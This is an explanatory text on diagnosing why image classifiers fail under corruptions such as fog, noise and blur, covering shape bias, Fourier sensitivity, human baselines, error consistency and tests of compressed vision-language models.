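A corruption score doesn't explain why a classifier fails in real fog, even if it predicts how well classifiers do there. A developer who wants to fix the classifier, or guess where else it will fail, has to look at its errors. That means breaking the average score into parts, proposing an explanation for the pattern, and running a new test that could prove the explanation wrong.

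### Breaking down the average

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained one network design on CIFAR-10 in several ways. These are some of their accuracies, with each corruption averaged over five severities:

| Test images | Ordinary training (%) | Trained with Gaussian noise (%) | AutoAugment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
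| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 78.3 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 86.1 |

Training with noise raised average accuracy by almost 6 points, but error in fog nearly tripled, from 10% to 28%. Anyone choosing a model for a foggy harbour by average accuracy would have picked the noise-trained network, which does much worse in fog than the ordinary one. The problem is partly visible in the mean corruption error, which improved only from 100 to 98 with the ordinary network as the reference, because this measure gives more weight to corruptions that the reference model handles well.

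The 90.0% in fog is an average over five severity levels. From mildest to harshest, the ordinary network scored 96.1%, 94.8%, 94.0%, 90.7% and 74.3%, so three quarters of the fall came in the last step. A plot of accuracy against severity, starting from clean accuracy at severity 0, makes such a sharp drop easy to see. The drop may partly reflect the settings, since the severity levels are not evenly spaced.

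Breaking results down by class takes more care. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so accuracy for one class under one condition has a 95% confidence interval of up to about 14 points either way. With 1,000 classes and 75 conditions, some combinations will look very weak by chance, so a tester who finds a weak class should confirm it on new images. Counting how often the model gives each wrong label also helps, because a model that labels every foggy picture an airship has a different problem from one that guesses at random.

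### Texture and shape

One popular explanation for poor corruption scores is that networks recognise objects by surface texture, which noise and rain easily disrupt, whereas people rely on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first tested people and networks on silhouettes and edge drawings. People recognised far more of them, but the networks might have failed because they had never seen drawings in training, rather than because they relied on texture.

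The team therefore built images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A program repainted photographs of objects in the textures of other pictures, producing 1,280 images across 16 categories. Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on a category, with instructions that mentioned neither shape nor texture. Four networks classified the same images. The score, usually called shape bias, counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

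$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers. AlexNet did so in 42.9%, GoogLeNet in 31.2%, ResNet-50 in 22.1% and VGG-16 in 17.2%. In a control experiment, people told to pick the texture still often picked the shape. The score ignores answers that match neither cue, which were common because some images were hard for both people and networks.

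To change the bias, the team repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This keeps the outlines but makes texture useless as a clue to the class. A ResNet-50 trained only on these stylized images had a shape bias of 81%. The corruption results were less clear-cut (lower is better in the last three columns):

| ResNet-50 training images | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE | Corruption error, Gaussian noise | Corruption error, defocus blur |
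|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 76.7 | 79.8 | 74.7 |
| Stylized | 60.2 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 88.8 |
| Both | 74.6 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 69.6 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 71.7 |

The network trained only on stylized images did about as well overall as the ordinary one, despite much lower clean accuracy. It was better on noise and worse on blur. Training on both kinds of image helped with 13 of the 15 corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvement to greater reliance on shape, but repainting photographs in thousands of styles is also a strong form of augmentation. A network that learned to rely on shape without seeing stylized images would be expected to improve under the first explanation, but not necessarily under the second.

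Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, trained such a network. They used a ResNet-18 and 20 ImageNet classes, and added edge drawings of the training photographs, which have outlines but no texture. They counted how often each network chose the shape on 100 cue-conflict images:

| Images added to the ordinary photographs | Shape answers, out of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
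|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.7 |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 62.0 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 77.6 |
| Stylized edge drawings | 55 | 71.8 |
| Edge drawings and stylized photographs | 62 | 71.6 |
| Stylized edge drawings blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0 |

All the networks scored about 87% on clean images, so ordinary accuracy can't explain the differences. Training on edge drawings quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network chose the shape only 22 times. Across the six networks, the correlation between the number of shape answers and accuracy on corrupted images is about −0.04. Six networks is a small sample, but Mummadi and colleagues report that the findings extend to 200 classes and to larger networks. They conclude that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that shape bias is a by-product.

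They also retrained the ordinary network on blurred images, changing only the scaling settings of its normalization layers. Accuracy under Gaussian blur rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. The network had therefore already learned features that survive blur, but gave them little weight.

Networks rely on texture far more than people do, and the cue-conflict test is good evidence of that. It is much less certain that this reliance causes their errors on corrupted images.

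### High and low frequencies

Yin and colleagues tried to explain why, in their results, training with noise helps on some corruptions and hurts on others. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves carry broad changes, such as the shift from dark sea to bright sky, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail and grain. A corruption can be analyzed the same way after subtracting the original image from the corrupted one. Noise has much more of its energy at high frequencies than photographs do, whereas fog and contrast changes act mainly at low ones.

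Their hypothesis was that noise training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and depend on broad patterns. It should then cope better with noise and many blurs, but worse with fog and low contrast. To test this, they added one wave at a time to the test images:

$$\tilde{x}_{i,j} = x + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

$U_{i,j}$ is a wave with vertical frequency $i$ and horizontal frequency $j$, $v$ is its strength, and $r$ is randomly 1 or −1. Plotting the error for every pair of frequencies gives a "Fourier heat map" of the network's sensitivity. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with noise made it much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest.

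They also forced networks to depend on particular frequencies by putting a filter in front of them. The ImageNet results fit the hypothesis well:

| ResNet-50 | Clean (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | Fog (%) | Contrast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 76.2 | 44.9 | 57.2 | 44.5 |
| Filter removes fine detail | 70.8 | 49.0 | 40.3 | 34.7 |
| Filter removes the broadest patterns | 75.0 | 39.8 | 64.6 | 49.1 |
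| No filter, trained with Gaussian noise | 74.3 | 69.6 | 47.4 | 35.8 |

The two filters have opposite effects, as the hypothesis predicts. The noise-trained network's 69.6% is weaker support, because the network was trained on Gaussian noise of similar strength.

When Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with the same frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The training did make the network more robust to individual low-frequency waves, so the drop in fog shows that frequency isn't the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail fairly easily, but can't ignore low frequencies because they contain most of what is in a photograph. Frequency is therefore a good guide to what noise training will do, but training on noise that matches the frequencies of fog is a poor way to fix failures in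 fog.

A heat map from one network may not apply to another. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture.

### Comparing models with people

A drop in accuracy counts as brittleness only if people can still classify the same images. If people fail too, the corruption may have destroyed the information needed to classify them. If the model succeeds where people fail, it may be using cues people can't see. In one experiment by Yin and colleagues, networks scored above 50% on ImageNet pictures reduced to fine detail that is nearly invisible to people.

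In the 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, people beat the networks on nearly all distortions, and their errors differed more from the networks' errors as the images got worse. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) is a larger study that covers 52 models and 17 datasets, including sketches, silhouettes, noise and blur. Ninety people classified images in 85,120 laboratory trials. The best models now matched or beat them on most of the datasets. Training on more images had the largest effect, although a vision transformer trained on 14 million images also did better than people on average. The largest models later beat people on LAION-C as well.

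People in the 2021 study saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern that interrupts visual processing. This makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. But the human score then measures what people recognise at a glance, and someone checking labels without a time limit might do better. A benchmark report should therefore give the viewing time, the number of people and the answer choices along with the human score.

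In a 2020 experiment by Shankar and colleagues, cited by Taori and colleagues, people did about equally well on the old and new ImageNet photographs, so the models' drop on ImageNetV2 looks like brittleness. But Engstrom and colleagues' crowd workers confirmed the new labels less readily. Both can be true because the human baseline for a dataset depends on the task people are given. Someone who studies a picture carefully may identify an object that a worker scanning a grid would miss.

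How brittle a classifier looks also depends on how the images were selected. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment by Ullman and colleagues, who cropped or shrank photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who were right dropped by 0.71 on average, compared with only 0.14 for machines. Ullman and colleagues concluded that people use features that the machines lack. But when a later study used a machine to find the critical step, the network had a larger drop than people did. A test set made of images selected because one observer fails on them will make that observer look unusually fragile, as ImageNet-A does with the ResNet-50.

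### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two classifiers that are both right on 80% of images may fail on the same fifth or on different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure this with *error consistency*. They count how often two observers, whether people or models, are both right or both wrong about an image, then correct for the agreement expected by chance:

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

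$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected if the errors were independent. Suppose each model is right on 800 of 1,000 images, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 68%. If the models share 100 of their 200 errors, they agree on 80% of the images and $\kappa$ is 0.375. If they share none, they agree on 60% and $\kappa$ is −0.25.

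On the cue-conflict images, $\kappa$ averaged 0.331 between two people and only 0.068 between a person and a ResNet-50. Between the ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system, it was 0.711. Even networks from different families made very similar mistakes, so one may be a poor backup for another. The 2021 study found the same pattern among newer models. The best of them were as accurate as people but still failed on different images than people did, although more training data made their errors more like people's on some datasets.

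Error consistency has a lower ceiling when the two accuracies differ. In the silhouette experiment, people averaged 75% and networks 54%, so $\kappa$ between an average person and an average network could not exceed about 0.56. The measure also ignores *which* wrong answer each observer gives, so two models that label the same blurred pedestrian "cyclist" and "lamp post" count as agreeing. A high $\kappa$ therefore doesn't prove that two models work the same way, though a value near zero is good evidence that they work differently.

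### Losing robustness during training

Yang and colleagues (2026) asked when in training a network becomes brittle. At many points during the training of a ResNet-18, they compared its internal features for clean and corrupted copies of the same images. In the early layers, the two sets of features were most similar near the start of training and then became less so, especially for severe corruptions. In deeper layers, the similarity did not steadily decline. They also found that AugMix makes the features of clean and corrupted images more similar in a ResNet-50's deeper layers but hardly changes them in its earliest ones.

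If a network's early layers become robust and then lose that robustness during training, protecting them should help. The team tested this on a ResNet-50. Freezing the early layers partway through training raised ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting them to an earlier state and then training them at a much lower learning rate raised it to 43.1%. A version with a stronger training recipe reached 46.5%, but the 39.2% baseline did not use that recipe, so the extra gain can't all be due to the early layers.

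The gains support the explanation but don't fully establish it, because freezing layers also limits how closely a network can fit its training images. Yang and colleagues also froze early layers taken from different stages of training and retrained the rest of the network. With layers from an early stage, the network's loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, changed more smoothly when they disturbed the images. This suggests that it matters when the layers are frozen, although smoothness is only an indirect sign of accuracy on corrupted images.

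### Compressed vision-language models under blur

Developers often compress models that answer questions about images to run on phones or robots. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared two small ones, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (about 7.6 billion parameters at 4 bits each) and SmolVLM2-500M (about half a billion at 16 bits each). Erol took 100 examples that both models had answered correctly, blurred the images moderately and ran the models again.

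Both models dropped from 100% to 97%. The 95% confidence interval for each drop runs from 0 to 7 points, so the experiment can't rule out a difference of several points between the two drops. Each model made three errors, and they shared none. With so few errors, chance would rarely produce a shared one, so the lack of overlap is little evidence about whether the models generally fail alike.

Erol also ran the 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. It scored 97% both before and after blurring, which Erol takes as a tentative sign that compression makes the model more sensitive to blur. The evidence is weak, because Erol had selected examples that the compressed version got right. That version started with a perfect score and could only get worse, while the 16-bit version started with three errors, and the two were equally accurate after blurring. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing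 the examples without looking at any model's answers, or by using a separate model to choose them.

### What a breakdown can miss

A breakdown of a model's errors shows where it fails, but usually leaves several possible causes. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, measured how differently the connections inside networks respond to different classes. For InceptionV3, an image classifier from Google, average separation fell from 0.365 on ordinary ImageNet photographs to 0.064 on the renditions in ImageNet-R. The classes were harder to tell apart inside the network, but the measurement can't show whether missing textures, unfamiliar colours or something else was responsible.

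Changing the suspected cause is a stronger test, though it can also mislead, as stylized training did. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) suspected that vision transformers rely too much on backgrounds. They retrained several on 1,500 images to base their decisions on meaningful parts, such as a bird's beak and wings, and robustness improved on five shifted test sets. But training on these parts worked better than training on the outline of the whole object, so ignoring the background is probably not the only reason for the improvement.

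Average accuracy can also hide poor results on a group that nobody thought to measure separately. If one image in twenty shows a pedestrian at night, and accuracy on those images falls from 90% to 30%, overall accuracy drops by only 3 points. Testers can only check for this if they record details such as lighting and location when they collect the images.

Finally, a model can pass every test in a benchmark and still fail on a shift the benchmark leaves out. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, point out that ImageNet-C doesn't include rotation, sideways shifts or covered objects. Geirhos and colleagues (2021) found that rotating images by 90 degrees caused a 50% drop in accuracy for networks trained against adversarial attacks.

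The missing test may be one that changes the question rather than the image. Erol showed the two vision-language models unblurred photographs of a plainly visible object and asked whether it was true that the object was *not* shown. On 100 photographs from one dataset, SmolVLM2 wrongly agreed every time and the compressed Qwen model 14 times. Part of this gap may reflect how well each model follows complicated instructions, but the blur test did not reveal it, because both models scored the same there.
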